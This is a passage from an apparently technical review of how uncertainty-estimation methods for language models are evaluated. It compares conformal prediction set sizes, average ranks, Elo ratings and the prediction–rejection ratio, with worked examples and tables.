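Ye and colleagues stress that a more accurate model can be less certain. On the dialogue task, InternLM was 19 percentage points more accurate than MPT but needed slightly larger sets. Such cases are exceptions, and set size largely repeats the information in accuracy. Averaged over the five tasks, the 11 models have nearly the same order by accuracy and by set size, with only three changing places. A model that ruled out the two added options and guessed blindly among the other four would need sets of about 3.6 options to include the right answer 90% of the time, which is roughly MPT's result.

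Using one format makes the tasks easier to compare and removes the need for a grader. But it also changes some tasks. Writing a summary tests much more than choosing one, which mainly tests reading. The randomly added options in the dialogue and summary sets are probably easy to reject, so these sets are still not equivalent to the others. The 90% guarantee only holds if the calibration questions resemble the test questions. Ye and colleagues used half of each set for calibration, so each task had its own conversion, as with rescaling.

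The guarantee also failed for free-form answers to TriviaQA questions. Each prediction set was built from 20 sampled answers, and sometimes none of the 20 was right. As a result, the sets contained a right answer for only 77% to 89% of questions, depending on the model.

### Averages, ranks and Elo ratings

The average AUROC over several question sets depends on the weight given to each set. If all 14 of Chuang and colleagues' sets count equally, mathematics gets 29% of the weight. If every question counts equally, it gets less than 6%. Neither weighting reflects the mix of questions people ask on their phones. Averaging reduces noise, since MultiArith's standard error of 0.06 adds only about 0.004 to that of an equal average of 14 sets. But an average can't show that a method helps on one set and hurts on another, as p(True) did for TinyLlama.

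Average ranks avoid the problem that some sets produce higher scores than others. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024), for example, gives each method's mean rank over nine question-answering and summarisation sets. The cost is that a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. Suppose two methods have these AUROC values:

| Method | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Average AUROC | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
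| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.33 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.67 |

A has the better average rank, although it wins two sets by negligible margins and loses one by a large margin. Ranks also depend on which other methods are tested. Adding two methods that score 0.70 and 0.71 on every set would worsen A's average rank to 2.00 and leave B's at 1.67, putting B ahead.

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each combination of model and question set is a game between two uncertainty methods, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. The winner gains points and the loser loses them, with larger changes for unexpected results. If the ratings are $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that A wins is

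$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In the two-method example, A wins two of three games, which gives it a lead of about 120 points.

Elo ratings can combine studies that tested only some of the same methods on some of the same sets, which is hard with ranks. When every method has results on every set, Elo and ranks give essentially the same order, because both depend on how many pairwise comparisons a method wins. Elo then has the same weaknesses as ranks. It ignores the size of each win, and adding the two extra methods would again put B ahead. Similar sets also count several times, so a method that suits short arithmetic problems would get separate wins on GSM8K, MultiArith and SVAMP.

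Ielanskyi and colleagues also calculate separate ratings for question answering, constrained writing and programming, and find that different methods lead on different tasks, which a single overall rating would hide. It would also hide their result for models without instruction tuning, where random scores got a high rating, which means that the real methods did little better than chance.

### The prediction–rejection ratio

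Vashurin and colleagues prefer the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) to AUROC for free-form text because PRR can use graded quality scores without a cutoff between right and wrong answers. The result still depends on the grader that supplies those scores.

PRR is also easier to compare across sets than AURC, because it largely adjusts for how many answers are right. Suppose a score is high for 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.70 at any accuracy. When accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, AURC falls from 0.37 to 0.06, while PRR rises only from 0.37 to 0.43.

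The ratio also depends on how many answers the system may withhold. Goloburda and colleagues set the limit at 75%. *ReDAct* (2026), a study of agents that hand difficult decisions to larger models, sets it at 50% so that very high rejection rates don't inflate the measured quality. The ten answers scored in the introduction show how much this limit can change the ratio.

| Largest share withheld | PRR |
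|---|---|
| 50% | .60 |
| 75% | .47 |
| All but one answer | .62 |

Every row uses the same scores and marks. The 75% limit gives the lowest value because it includes the point where one of the three remaining answers is wrong but leaves out the two later points where all the remaining answers are right. PRR values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same limit.
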